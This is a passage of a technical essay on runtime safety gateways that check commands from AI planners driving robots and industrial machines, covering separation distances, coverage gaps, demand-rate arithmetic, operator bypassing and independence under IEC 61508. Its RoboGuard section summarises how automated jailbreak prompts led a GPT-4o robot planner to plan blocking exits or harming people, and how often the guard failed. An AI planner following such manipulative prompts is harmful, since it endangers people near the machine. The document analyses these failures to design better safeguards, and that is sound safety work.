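Nobody can measure the gateway's coverage directly, because that would require a complete list of the dangerous commands the planner might send. Designers have to argue that the gateway covers each hazard, one at a time. The argument can be nearly conclusive for a hazard such as a robot arm hitting a person, but for other hazards the gateway has no information about the danger.

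### The condition for passing a command

A command may be harmless when it starts but leave the arm moving too fast and too close to a person to stop in time. The gateway therefore has to check whether the arm could still stop safely from the state the command would leave it in.

Let *x* be the present state of the machine and its surroundings, such as the joint positions, the speeds and the distance to the nearest person. Let *u* be the proposed command. Let *w* be a disturbance, which is anything the gateway doesn't control, such as a person's next step or an error in a measurement. The designer chooses the set *W* of disturbances that the gateway must cope with. The function *f* gives the state at the gateway's next check. The gateway may pass *u* only if

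*f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) ∈ *R* for every *w* in *W*.

*R* is the set of states from which the gateway's stopping procedure can bring the machine to a lasting safe state without injuring anyone, for every disturbance in *W*. The machine must also stay within its limits between checks.

*R* is smaller than the set of states in which nobody is being hurt, which *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls the constraint set. A safe set lies inside the constraint set and contains only states from which some series of commands keeps the machine in the safe set. An arm moving at full speed ten centimetres from somebody's head meets the constraint because it has not touched anyone, but it is already outside *R*.

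Safety then follows by induction. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (2022) applies the argument to a robot arm that starts at rest. The arm carries out its next step only if the software has verified a path from the end of that step to a full stop. If the check fails, the arm follows the last verified stopping path. The Simplex architecture works the same way, with an ellipsoid as *R*.

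A gateway needs a command that will keep the system safe, and it needs to have that command ready without asking the planner. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a robust control invariant set as one where every state has an input that keeps the next state inside the set under every allowed disturbance. This guarantees that a suitable input exists, but the gateway still needs a way to produce it. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) requires a backup policy to bring the system into a known safe set within a fixed time. The backup controller in *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) does this over a fixed number of steps and keeps the system within all limits on the way, under every allowed disturbance.

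Calculating *R* exactly is possible only for small problems. Wang and colleagues recommend numerical methods when the state has few quantities and engineers have equations for the machine. Their running example, a car on a race track, has five quantities. An arm with six joints has twelve, a position and a speed for each joint, and including the people in the cell adds more. For large problems they prefer methods that learn the safe set from data, but a learned safe set would put AI inside the gateway. Designers can instead use a simple set that they know is too small. The gateway then refuses some harmless commands, but it doesn't pass dangerous ones.

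### The protective separation distance

For the robot cell, *R* can depend mostly on a distance. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work near people, gives a method for calculating the protective separation distance. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) explains the terms in the calculation, which include how far the person and the robot each move before the robot stops and how far a hand can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it.

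Suppose the arm moves towards a person at 1.0 metre per second while the person walks towards it at 1.6. The gateway takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.4 seconds to stop, travelling another 0.2 metres.

| Contribution | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks during reaction and stopping | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.8 m |
| Arm moves before the brakes act | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.1 m |
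| Arm moves while braking | given | 0.2 m |
| Allowances for reach and measurement error | given | 0.1 m |
| Total | | 1.2 m |

The gateway must trigger the stop before the gap falls below 1.2 metres. It can check this using only its own scanner and encoders.

The gateway can use the same calculation to decide how far to limit a command. With the same braking, an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second stops in 0.1 seconds and needs a gap of about 0.46 metres. If somebody stands 0.8 metres away, the gateway can allow about 0.62 metres per second. Wang and colleagues describe filters that choose the permitted command closest to the proposed one. They find these filters smoother than switching to the fallback at the last moment, which can make a machine jerk back and forth at the boundary.

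The result is only as reliable as the set *W*. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective devices, sets speeds of 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. Somebody who runs at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in the half second before the arm stops, so the gateway would need a distance of 1.9 metres. A gateway set to 1.2 metres would act too late, even if every part of it worked. If the arm picks up a part heavier than the designer assumed, it also takes longer to stop, so the gateway must either weigh the part or be set for the heaviest one.

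### Harmful commands within the limits

The distance check works because the danger depends on a few quantities that the gateway measures. Other commands can stay within every movement limit and still injure people.

Suppose the cell also handles liquids, and the planner tells the arm to empty container 7 into the cleaning bath. The arm moves slowly, nobody is near, and every joint stays within range. But container 7 holds acid and the bath contains bleach, which give off chlorine when mixed. The admission condition does not rule out this command, because *x* contains positions and speeds, which are the same whatever the container holds.

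The designer can add the substance to *x* by fitting a barcode reader and giving the gateway a table of permitted combinations. This covers a planner that picks the wrong container, but not a container that somebody has refilled without changing the label.

The gateway could also monitor the effects of commands. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) distinguishes between checking an AI's output and checking the state of the system it controls. Many systems change slowly enough for a monitor to observe a command's effects before intervening, which leaves the AI the most freedom. If a wrong ingredient slowly heats a reactor, the gateway can start the cooling without identifying the ingredient. With chlorine, however, the harm has already occurred by the time a gas detector responds. Monitoring effects therefore widens coverage only where harm develops slowly and can still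 be reversed.

#### Sequences of permitted steps

Pouring either bleach or acid into an empty bath is a normal operation, but doing both without rinsing in between is dangerous. A gateway that checks each message separately would pass both.

The gateway needs a memory to recognise commands that are dangerous only because of earlier ones. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a safety filter for rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "no acid after bleach until the bath has been rinsed". It defines failure as a history of states after which the rule can no longer be satisfied, and the filter intervenes only when the proposed action would lead to such a history. The bath rule needs only one stored bit, which records whether bleach has gone in since the last rinse. The designer can treat this bit as one more quantity in *x*.

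This works only for sequences that somebody has thought of. With 20 operations there are 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 ordered triples, and a planner that works all day produces sequences of hundreds of operations, so nobody can review every possible sequence. Designers who rely on the gateway can reply that they don't need to, as long as every harmful sequence passes through a state that the gateway recognises as dangerous. For example, a sensor that detects parts on the edge of a table will detect a heavy part left there, whichever sequence led to it. This reasoning is sound, but it requires a sensor for every such state.

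#### Commands that the planner doesn't send

Coverage counts only dangerous proposals, so it leaves out commands the planner fails to send, such as the one to open the reactor's cooling valve. The gateway can deal with this only by opening the valve itself when the temperature passes a limit. This is a separate safety function with its own sensor, required level and response time. The designer has to identify the need for it by studying the plant, since the planner's messages won't show it.

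### Programs that passed a check and failed in the plant

In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm can get past a check on form. They asked language models to write programs for programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that read sensors and switch motors, conveyors and grippers. The benchmark runs each of its 100 tasks under several conditions, such as a slower gripper or a different starting position, for a total of 473 combinations.

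Every program first had to pass a check of its text, which confirmed that it had the required structure, declared its inputs and outputs correctly and contained no instruction to overwrite a sensor reading. Programs that passed then ran in a simulated plant, where devices take time to respond and workpieces can be held, dropped or left behind.

The table covers programs the models wrote in one attempt, three per task. Kim and colleagues report failures and violations together, along with the underlying counts, from which the last column is calculated.

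| Model | Cases that passed the check | Task failure, safety violation or both | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,393 | 37.3% | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,170 | 30.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,028 | 33.2% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,299 | 49.5% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 924 | 46.9% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o | 219 | 87.7% | 26.5% |

For GPT-5.5, 520 of the 1,393 accepted cases went wrong. In 289 of them, the program failed to do its job, which costs money, but broke no safety rule. The other 231 matter for a gateway because the program broke a safety constraint, for example by moving a device when an interlock forbade it. In 16 of those 231 cases, the program also completed the task, so an owner who looked only at production would not have noticed the violation.

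In one example from Kim and colleagues, a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper closes a little slowly, the lift goes up without the workpiece. Both commands are permitted and come in the right order. A gateway could prevent the mistake with a rule that the lift may rise only when a sensor confirms the grip.

Violations were far more common when several jobs shared equipment. GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety constraint in 1.7 per cent of cases on the easy motion tasks, which involve a single function, and in 65.1 per cent on the hard ones, where independent jobs compete for the same devices. This suggests that rules about single commands would miss much of the danger. However, the hard motion tasks also have about 128 input and output signals on average, compared with about 9 for the easy ones, which may explain part of the difference.

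More elaborate checks did not reliably help. Kim and colleagues adapted four published methods that compile, test or formally verify the program before submitting it, and found no consistent improvement in the plant. One program passed a formal check of its properties but never released its workpiece. It treated a sensor signal as permission to let go, when the signal meant that the receiving station had received the part. The language model that wrote the properties had made the same mistake, so the check missed it. Holding on to the part was not dangerous, but the same misunderstanding about a cooling valve could be.

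PLCWorld does not measure the coverage of a command gateway. Its common check analyses the program once and uses no data from the plant, whereas the robot cell's gateway compares each command with the state of the cell. The benchmark's scoring software is closer to a gateway. Kim and colleagues wrote 542 deliberately faulty programs to test it, and each one triggered the intended rule under at least one condition. But the scoring software has the exact position of every simulated workpiece, and it only has to record violations, not prevent them.

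The percentages also don't indicate how often a planner would send dangerous commands to a real machine. Kim and colleagues have not compared the simulated responses with physical equipment, the simulator leaves out contact forces, and the models wrote complete programs without feedback from running them.

### The rating of the gateway's sensors

A gateway can recognise more dangers if it has more sensors, but the safety rating must then cover every sensor it relies on. A designer cannot connect an ordinary camera to a PL d controller and claim PL d for the combination.

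Suppose a spill of the wrong liquid could seriously injure somebody, and the risk graph gives PL d for the function that prevents it. The controller and the drive circuits together fail dangerously 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which leaves 8.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ for whatever identifies the container. If the planner names a wrong container once an hour, the identification can accept at most about one in 1.2 million of these errors.

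A barcode reader with two independent readings and a checksum might achieve this. If the designer uses a neural network to recognise containers from camera images, testers would have to show it about 3.5 million wrong containers, without it accepting any, to support the figure with 95 per cent confidence. The images would also have to include glare, dirt and half-torn labels.

The network would then be at usage level A1 in TR 5469, where there is no known method for Class III AI. A designer who added the gateway to avoid rating an AI component would now have to rate a different one. The new component would at least be easier to assess, because it performs a single narrow task and testers can collect examples with known answers.

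Ding and colleagues faced this choice with a robot that carried its own laser sensor and stopped for obstacles. They kept this function because it was useful, but left it out of the safety argument because nobody had established its performance level or independence. A camera in the robot cell could be used in the same way if, like the planner's reports, it can only make the robot more cautious than the rated sensors require. The designer cannot then claim coverage for hazards that only the camera detects.

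Sensing also determines how closely people and robots can work together. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes the usual industrial solution, a light curtain that stops the robot when anybody crosses it. The curtain does not have to track the person afterwards. Methods that calculate every position the person and the robot could reach let the robot keep moving with somebody about 0.2 metres away, but they depend on continuous measurements of the person's posture. Working this closely therefore requires much more capable sensing, all of which has to meet the rating.

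If the gateway must use AI to perceive its surroundings, the stop at least should not depend on that AI. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that uses estimates of the full state while they are reliable. When a monitor reports an anomaly, the controller switches to a fallback that uses only the measurements that are still reliable. The fallback leads to a state that is safe without the lost information, such as a flying vehicle standing still on the ground. This still depends on the monitor detecting that the estimate is wrong, so the monitor becomes part of the safety function too, and it may raise no alarm when a network misses a person with high confidence.

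### A language model inside the gateway

Some dangers depend on context that a laser scanner cannot measure. For example, a robot parked in a doorway is usually harmless but can be deadly during a fire. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which was designed to cover such cases by using a language model in the gateway. RoboGuard checks whole plans before a robot carries them out.

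RoboGuard works in two stages. In the first, a language model receives a few general rules, a description of the robot's commands and a map of the places, objects and people around it. The rules in the experiments were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. The model translates them into precise constraints for the current situation, such as not driving to the region where a person is standing. It never receives the user's instructions, so a user cannot use them to make it drop a rule.

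The second stage uses conventional software, not a language model, to turn the constraints into a state machine and run the proposed plan through it step by step. If the plan ends in an accepted state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise the software substitutes behaviour that satisfies the constraints. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the outcome complies with the constraints whatever the planner proposes, but their proof doesn't cover whether the constraints are the right ones.

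The main test used 70 harmful requests in each of three simulated environments. The requests were ten versions each of seven behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or knocking a shelf onto somebody. The planner, which used GPT-4o, refused nearly all of them when asked directly. Manipulative prompts written by an automated method succeeded in 92.3 per cent of cases without RoboGuard and in 2.3 per cent with it. RoboGuard therefore stopped about 97.5 per cent of the unsafe plans, and the robot still completed all the harmless tasks. Attackers who could observe the internal state of RoboGuard and its map succeeded in 5.2 per cent of cases.

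This is good evidence that a gateway can recognise dangers that nobody wrote down as a limit on speed or position, but the result is far from what a safety function needs. The remaining failures came from the first stage, which sometimes produced the wrong constraints or none. In some tests, the model had to realise that a hammer can be a weapon. Such mistakes are systematic, so the 2.3 per cent is not a PFD. The planner and the checking model were both GPT-4o, which makes it more likely that both misunderstood the same scene.

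The result also depended on the checking model's settings. In one environment, attacks succeeded in 4.3 per cent of cases when the model reasoned step by step, and in 12.8 per cent when it wrote the constraints straight away. The figure rose to 25.7 per cent when the model's choice of words was also made more random. An owner who changed these settings to save time would weaken the gateway without changing any of its rules.

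On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 manipulative requests. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The robot's map must also be accurate. When the map contained no people, RoboGuard set no constraint against hitting anyone until the robot found a person. That is reasonable for a slow robot with a working camera, but it means the camera and mapping software would need the gateway's rating too.

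For the robot cell, a checker like RoboGuard would be most useful as an additional filter in front of the rated gateway. It could catch many of the commands that the distance check cannot recognise. But the designer could not give the checker a performance level, and so could not count the hazards from those commands as covered to PL d.

### When refusing or stopping is unsafe

The admission condition assumes that a safe stop exists, as it does for the arm. Elsewhere a refusal can itself cause the accident.

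Refusing a command can be dangerous in the middle of an operation. Suppose the planner opens an inlet valve to a tank and the gateway then refuses the command to open the outlet, because somebody is standing near the pipe. The tank keeps filling. The gateway should have passed the first command only if it could end the operation itself, for example by closing the inlet. The condition on *R* requires this, but a gateway that compares single messages with a list of limits doesn't check whether it can do so.

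Winther and Fredriksen set out what a designer must show for a monitor that hands control to a conventional program. The monitor must detect the problem and transfer control before the system becomes unsafe. The conventional program must then be able to keep the system out of the unsafe state. Neither the AI nor the monitor must be able to make that program fail. They argue that whether the transfer can happen in time depends mainly on how fast the process can change.

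Humanoid robots show how hard it can be to meet the second requirement. Ding and colleagues, four engineers at Siemens, studied a walking robot that carries small cubes between two workstations in a space of 3 by 1.5 metres. Safety engineers normally treat a machine without power as safe, but a walking robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. To be safe, it has to stand still and keep its balance, which takes power, sensors and working software. Ding and colleagues call this difference the fail-passive gap.

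The humanoid cell has a light curtain on its open side and a safety controller that sends the stop signal to the robot by radio. Conventional methods can rate this part of the stop function. In the Siemens design for an ordinary emergency stop, used for comparison, two contactors then cut the power, with a dangerous failure rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. In the humanoid cell, the robot's balancing software replaces the contactors. Nobody has established a failure rate for this software, so the complete function has no performance level, however good the light curtain is.

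A gentler stop doesn't remove the difficulty. The robot may topple if it stops too abruptly, and if the signal arrives while one foot is in the air, it has to finish the step first. The mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response of the whole system at about 1.1 seconds, which is consistent with their measured radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds. However, the system tolerates up to 192 milliseconds of radio silence before it reacts, and including that brings the total closer to 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the workspace, and the robot may be walking towards them.

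In 12 trials the engineers interrupted communication in four ways, and each time the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. The results are encouraging, but with only 12 trials the failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The trials also didn't include a fault in the balancing software.

If an AI planner directed such a robot, a gateway could refuse a dangerous command at PL e and still have no rated way to make the robot safe afterwards. For now, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting how often the robot has to make such stops, keeping its walking speed low enough for the balance controller to recover, and physically protecting people in case it falls.

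## How the rate of dangerous proposals affects the rating

Two planners that use the same gateway might make dangerous proposals at very different rates, one once a year and the other once an hour. By the arithmetic, this difference matters for dangerous commands that the gateway cannot recognise, but hardly matters for random faults in the gateway's hardware. Supporters of the unrated design argue that it hardly matters overall, because the gateway blocks the dangerous commands at either rate.

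All the inputs below are illustrative and have not been measured in a real cell. The robot cell's planner sends 60 commands an hour, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. The gateway therefore receives 6 × 10⁻³ demands an hour from the planner, or about 53 a year, which is well into high-demand mode.

### Demands and refusals

Designers need not count every refusal by the gateway as a demand on the safety function. IEC TS 63394 lets them count only the events in which harm would occur if the function did not act, and notes that the function may act more often than that. Suppose the gateway refuses one command in 100, or about 14 a day, mostly because its limits are cautious, and only one refusal in 100 prevents an injury. The risk calculation then uses 53 dangerous proposals a year, although people working in the cell see all 5,256 refusals.

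### Random faults in the gateway

Suppose the protective chain develops dangerous faults that its self-tests miss at a rate *λ* of 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. A technician tests the whole chain once a year, so the test interval *T* is 8,760 hours. A fault can arise at any point in the year, so on average it lasts half a year before the test reveals it. The chain is therefore out of action for a fraction *λT*/2 of the time, or about 0.22 per cent. If dangerous proposals arrive at a rate *d*, the low-demand formula gives the frequency of the hazardous event as

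*h* = *d* × *λT*/2.

At 10⁻⁵ demands per hour, or about one every 11 years, *h* is 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. At the planner's rate of 6 × 10⁻³ demands per hour, the formula gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is impossible because the arm would injure people 26 times as often as the gateway breaks down.

The formula fails because it assumes that a broken chain stays broken until the yearly test, even after an accident. In practice, the first accident reveals the fault, and the owner repairs the chain before restarting the cell. Each fault can then cause at most one accident, so *h* cannot exceed *λ*. According to IEC TS 63394, the formulas in IEC 61508 assume that demands are at least ten times less frequent than these full tests. With yearly tests, that allows at most one demand every ten years.

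A formula for both cases needs the probability that a dangerous proposal arrives after the fault but before the next test. If proposals arrive independently at a constant rate, the result is

*h* = *λ* × [1 − (1 − *e*^(−*dT*))/(*dT*)].

When *dT* is small, the bracketed term is close to *dT*/2, which gives the low-demand formula again. As *dT* grows, the term approaches 1 and *h* approaches *λ*.

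| Dangerous proposals | Demands a year | *h* by the low-demand formula | *h* with repair after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 million | 0.09 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 in 600,000 | 0.9 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 60,000 | 8.8 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 53 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 100 | 5,256 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

A planner that makes one dangerous proposal in 100 raises *h* by only about 2 per cent compared with one that makes one in 10,000. The ceiling of 5 × 10⁻⁷ is also below the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶, so the chain meets this limit for random faults with any planner. A perfect planner would hardly lower *h*, because people who walk into the arm's path also create demands.

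The planner makes more difference where demands are rare. Suppose a conventional controller in a process plant causes 10⁻⁵ demands an hour on a shutdown function with the same *λ* and *T*. The hazardous event then occurs about once in 5,400 years. If an AI planner replaces the controller and causes 6 × 10⁻³ demands an hour, the event occurs about once in 230 years. A plant that can tolerate one such event in 1,000 years would no longer meet its target, even though the shutdown function is the same.

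### Gaps in coverage

A gateway that cannot recognise a danger passes the command even when all its parts work, so no test finds a fault and no repair removes the risk. If a share *g* of the dangerous proposals lies outside the gateway's coverage, the arm carries them out at a rate of

*h* = *d* × *g*.

With a gap of 1 per cent, this is 6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, or about one accident every two years, roughly 120 times the rate from random faults. The accident rate also has no upper limit, so ten times as many dangerous proposals cause ten times as many accidents. After an accident, the owner can add a rule or a sensor for that particular danger, but the next accident may have a different cause.

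To stay within the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶, the gateway may miss at most about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ of the dangerous proposals, or one in 6,000. If the designer counts random faults towards the same limit, they use up half of it, and the permitted share falls to about one in 12,000. The limit is a reasonable benchmark for missed proposals because the injury is the same, although the PL d band strictly applies to failures of the safety function, and a gap in coverage is not such a failure. RoboGuard's miss rate of about 2.5 per cent is 150 times the permitted one in 6,000, but the plans it missed came from deliberate attacks rather than ordinary mistakes.

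Design faults in the gateway have the same effect as gaps. Suppose its software miscalculates the distance to a person whenever the arm is folded in a certain way. Every dangerous proposal that involves this position gets through until somebody corrects the software, so the number of accidents again depends on the number of proposals. The rate *λ* does not include such faults.

### The planner's permitted rate

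Without a gateway, the PL d limit allows the planner one dangerous proposal in 60 million. A gateway that misses 1 per cent of dangerous proposals raises the limit by a factor of 100, to one in 600,000.

If the gateway misses 10 per cent of dangerous proposals, the planner may make at most one dangerous proposal in 6 million. That rate is exactly 10⁻⁵ an hour, the limit IEC 61508 sets for an unrated control system. If the gateway missed a larger share, the planner would become safety-related.

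This seems to support the graded view, since a better gateway allows a worse planner. But the calculation uses the same gap for every hazard. For the arm hitting a person, the gateway may miss only a few unusual cases, such as somebody running. For mixing acid with bleach, a gateway that cannot identify the liquids misses every dangerous proposal, so it does not allow a worse planner. An average gap of 1 per cent would hide this difference, so the designer has to do the calculation separately for each hazard.

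When the gateway misses a hazard completely, safety depends on the planner's commands throughout normal operation. Lundteigen counts such control functions as part of functional safety and says they are common in machinery. The planner then needs a rating for that hazard, even if it needs none for others. The designer can avoid this requirement by adding a rated sensor or removing the hazard, for example by keeping acid out of the cell.

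The number of dangerous proposals that the gateway refuses is a poor guide to the remaining risk. Suppose developers use the gateway's log to correct the planner and eliminate 90 per cent of the dangerous proposals that the gateway recognises. The planner now looks ten times safer in the log, but the dangerous proposals that the gateway does not recognise still arrive 6 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, and their share of all dangerous proposals has risen from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. To show that their rate is below 10⁻⁶ an hour, the owner would still need the 3 million failure-free hours calculated for the graded view.

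The arithmetic also supports placing the planner at usage level C of TR 5469 rather than level D. The number of dangerous proposals affects safety except in the case of random faults in high-demand mode, where it has almost no effect.

### Self-tests in a Category 2 gateway

Even for random faults, the demand rate matters in a Category 2 gateway, which has a single working channel and generally needs at least 100 self-tests for every demand. The tests need to be this frequent because a demand may arrive after the channel has failed but before the next test. For each fault that the test can detect, the probability of this is about 0.5 per cent with 100 tests per demand and about 2 per cent with 25. The third edition of ISO 13849-1 allowed ratios as low as 25, according to a DGUV guide to its calculation software, SISTEMA. Designers should check whether the edition in force still allows this.

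Suppose the robot cell's gateway tests itself before every command, which makes 60 tests an hour, and people cause one demand every two hours. If one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, the gateway runs about 119 tests per demand and meets the usual condition. If an update to the language model raises the rate to one in 100, the ratio falls to about 55, and the gateway no longer meets the condition, although nobody has changed the gateway. To meet the condition, the planner may make at most one dangerous proposal in 600.

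A similar limit applies to tests that rely on the machine's normal work, such as measuring how the arm slows down at the end of each movement to check the drives. Under IEC TS 63394, a designer may claim that such tests find up to 99 per cent of dangerous faults if the ratio of tests to demands is at least 100. The limit is 90 per cent if the ratio is at least 10, and 60 per cent if it is lower but above 1. When the ratio in the robot cell falls from 119 to 55, the share of dangerous faults that the designer must treat as undetected rises from 1 to 10 per cent.

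According to IEC TS 63394, the hazard rate does not depend significantly on the demand rate in the other categories of ISO 13849. This is an advantage in the two-channel designs (Categories 3 and 4), because the second channel can still stop the arm after the first has failed. It only means that every dangerous fault is likely to cause an accident in the untested single-channel designs (Categories B and 1).

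A designer with an unusual test rate can calculate the PFH directly, using a method in a technical report that ISO released in March 2026. The method uses Markov models, which treat a system as a set of states with a constant rate for each change from one state to another. According to a summary of ISO's draft, the method supports different test rates, but users must check whether its assumptions apply to their system. Constant rates suit electronic parts better than language models, whose mistakes come in clusters.

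### Recovery after a stop

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a UK professional body, warns in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that an AI system might increase the number of demands on a safety-related system. This would raise the risk that the safety-related system responds incorrectly, or puts the equipment into an abnormal recovery state in which harm is more likely. The IET still expects many AI components to need a rule-based protective layer that keeps them within safe limits.

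The risk of an incorrect response is limited for random faults, but not for gaps and design faults. The recovery risk is separate because it arises even when the gateway responds correctly. For example, if the gateway stops the arm halfway to a tray while the arm is holding a heavy part, somebody has to go in, support the part and release the gripper.

If one such recovery in 100,000 injured somebody, and every dangerous proposal led to a recovery, a planner that makes one dangerous proposal in 10,000 would cause 6 × 10⁻⁸ injuries an hour. A planner that makes one in 100 would cause 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the PL d limit. A more reliable gateway would not reduce either rate.

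The designer can have the gateway refuse dangerous commands before the arm moves, so that the planner can choose another task without anybody entering the cell. Stops during a movement are harder to avoid, because some of them happen when a person steps into the arm's path.

### Bypassing a gateway that refuses too often

People also disable safeguards that get in the way of their work. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), a report for the German accident insurers, examines how often this happens and why. Citing around 1,000 safety experts, the insurers' federation said in a statement on the report that people had permanently or temporarily tampered with protective devices on at least 37 per cent of stationary industrial machines. One reason was to simplify or speed up the work.

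The figure comes from experts' estimates rather than inspections, so it is less precise than it looks. Later accounts also describe it differently. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) applies the 37 per cent to protective devices rather than machines, while DGUV refers to over a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines. The study is also 20 years old and does not cover gateways for AI planners. But DGUV says that defeated safeguards still repeatedly cause accidents, and that safety experts in all industries continue to see safeguards being defeated.

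While the robot cell's gateway is bypassed, the arm carries out every dangerous proposal, and these arrive about once a week. The average stays below 10⁻⁶ an hour only if the gateway is out of use for no more than about an hour and a half a year. Bypassing it for a single eight-hour shift raises the year's average to about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is in the PL b band.

Tighter limits can therefore make the cell more dangerous. If the gateway misses five dangerous proposals in 10,000 and nobody bypasses it, the arm carries out 3 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous commands an hour. The designer then tightens the limits so that the gateway misses only one in 10,000 but refuses many more harmless commands. If the delays lead an operator to bypass the gateway for one shift a year, the average rate of dangerous commands rises to about 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, twice the original rate.

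IEC TS 63394 requires a check for incentives to defeat safeguards, where relevant, before a machine enters service and at periodic inspections. For the robot cell, the inspector could count the refusals and measure the working time lost to them. If an operator had to spend three minutes on each of the 14 daily refusals, the cell would lose 42 minutes a day. If the planner moves on to another task by itself, most refusals take up none of the operator's time.

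A better planner would also reduce refusals, but people would still have other reasons to bypass the gateway. KANBrief reports that people defeat safeguards on new machines as well as old ones, often because there is no safe way to set up, adjust or troubleshoot the machine. The robot cell therefore needs a separate mode for this work. For example, the arm could move slowly, and only while a technician holds down an enabling switch, so that the technician can adjust the gripper without disabling the gateway.

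## How independence between planner and gateway is demonstrated

Most of the accident rates calculated so far are based on the assumption that a dangerous proposal and a gateway failure coincide only by chance. A shared weakness could make them coincide much more often. Suppose the planner and the gateway use the same map of the robot cell, and somebody moves a walkway without updating the map. The planner proposes a fast movement across the new walkway, and the gateway permits it because the map shows no walkway there.

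### Two claims to prove

A designer who calls the gateway independent makes two claims. The first is non-interference, meaning that no fault in the planner can make the gateway fail dangerously. The second is that no shared cause is likely to produce a dangerous proposal and a gateway failure together. A design can satisfy either claim without the other. A ten-million-character message from the planner that crashed the gateway's software while the drives were running would be interference. An outdated map used by both components would be a shared cause, even though neither component had disturbed the other.

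Non-interference is easier to test because the planner can reach the gateway only through one link. Engineers can replace the planner with a test program that sends the worst messages they can devise, without needing to understand the language model. This test can't reveal that the planner and gateway share a map, because the test program doesn't use one. To find shared causes, engineers have to list everything that both components depend on and work out what happens when each item goes wrong.

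The two claims matter to different degrees. When demands are frequent, random faults in the protective chain can cause accidents no more often than the faults occur, which was 5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour in the earlier example. This limit holds even if the planner sends a dangerous command at the moment of each fault. It no longer holds if the planner can crash the gateway, because those crashes add to the failure rate.

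Shared causes matter more where demands are rare. In the process plant with 10⁻⁵ demands an hour, the hazardous event occurred 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour. If 5 per cent of the shutdown function's failures also created a demand, they would add 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ events an hour, more than doubling the total. With design faults and gaps in coverage, shared causes matter at any demand rate, because the planner's dangerous proposals may cluster in situations that the gateway handles badly.

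### The clauses in IEC 61508

Clause 7.6 of Part 1 covers allocation, in which the designer divides the required risk reduction among several systems. Two protective systems that each fail on one demand in 100 would both fail on one in 10,000 if they were independent. But if a tenth of each system's failures affect both, they would both fail on about one demand in 1,000.

The 2010 edition therefore lets the designer multiply the figures only if simultaneous failures are unlikely enough for the required integrity. The systems should also use different approaches and technologies, and should not share operating, maintenance or test procedures, or any service, such as a power supply, whose failure would make them all fail dangerously. A designer who can't meet all these conditions needs an analysis showing that the systems are still independent enough. In the robot cell, the clause applies to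 the planner only if the planner receives credit for reducing risk, as it does on the graded view. Without that credit, the planner still has to meet the separation condition for unrated control systems.

Under Part 2, if a system performs both safety functions and other functions, all its hardware and software counts as safety-related unless the designer shows that a failure of the other functions cannot cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. The probability of such a failure must be low compared with the highest SIL involved. The robot cell's scanner, controller and drive circuits account for 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour that SIL 2 allows. That leaves 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour for everything else, or about one failure in 200 years, so watching a cell run cannot demonstrate independence.

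Part 3 has the same rule for software. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023) explains what assessors should look for. Safety software and other software must have separate access to every resource, including memory, processor time, inputs and outputs, and the operating system's data structures. The developer must show either that the two are completely independent or that the design controls any breach of independence, and must document the reasoning. If software performs safety functions with different SILs, the highest SIL applies to all of it unless the developer shows that the functions are independent of each other.

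These rules discourage developers from running the planner on the gateway's computer. If the developer failed to demonstrate the separation, the language model would have to meet the software requirements for SIL 2.

#### Two programs on one computer

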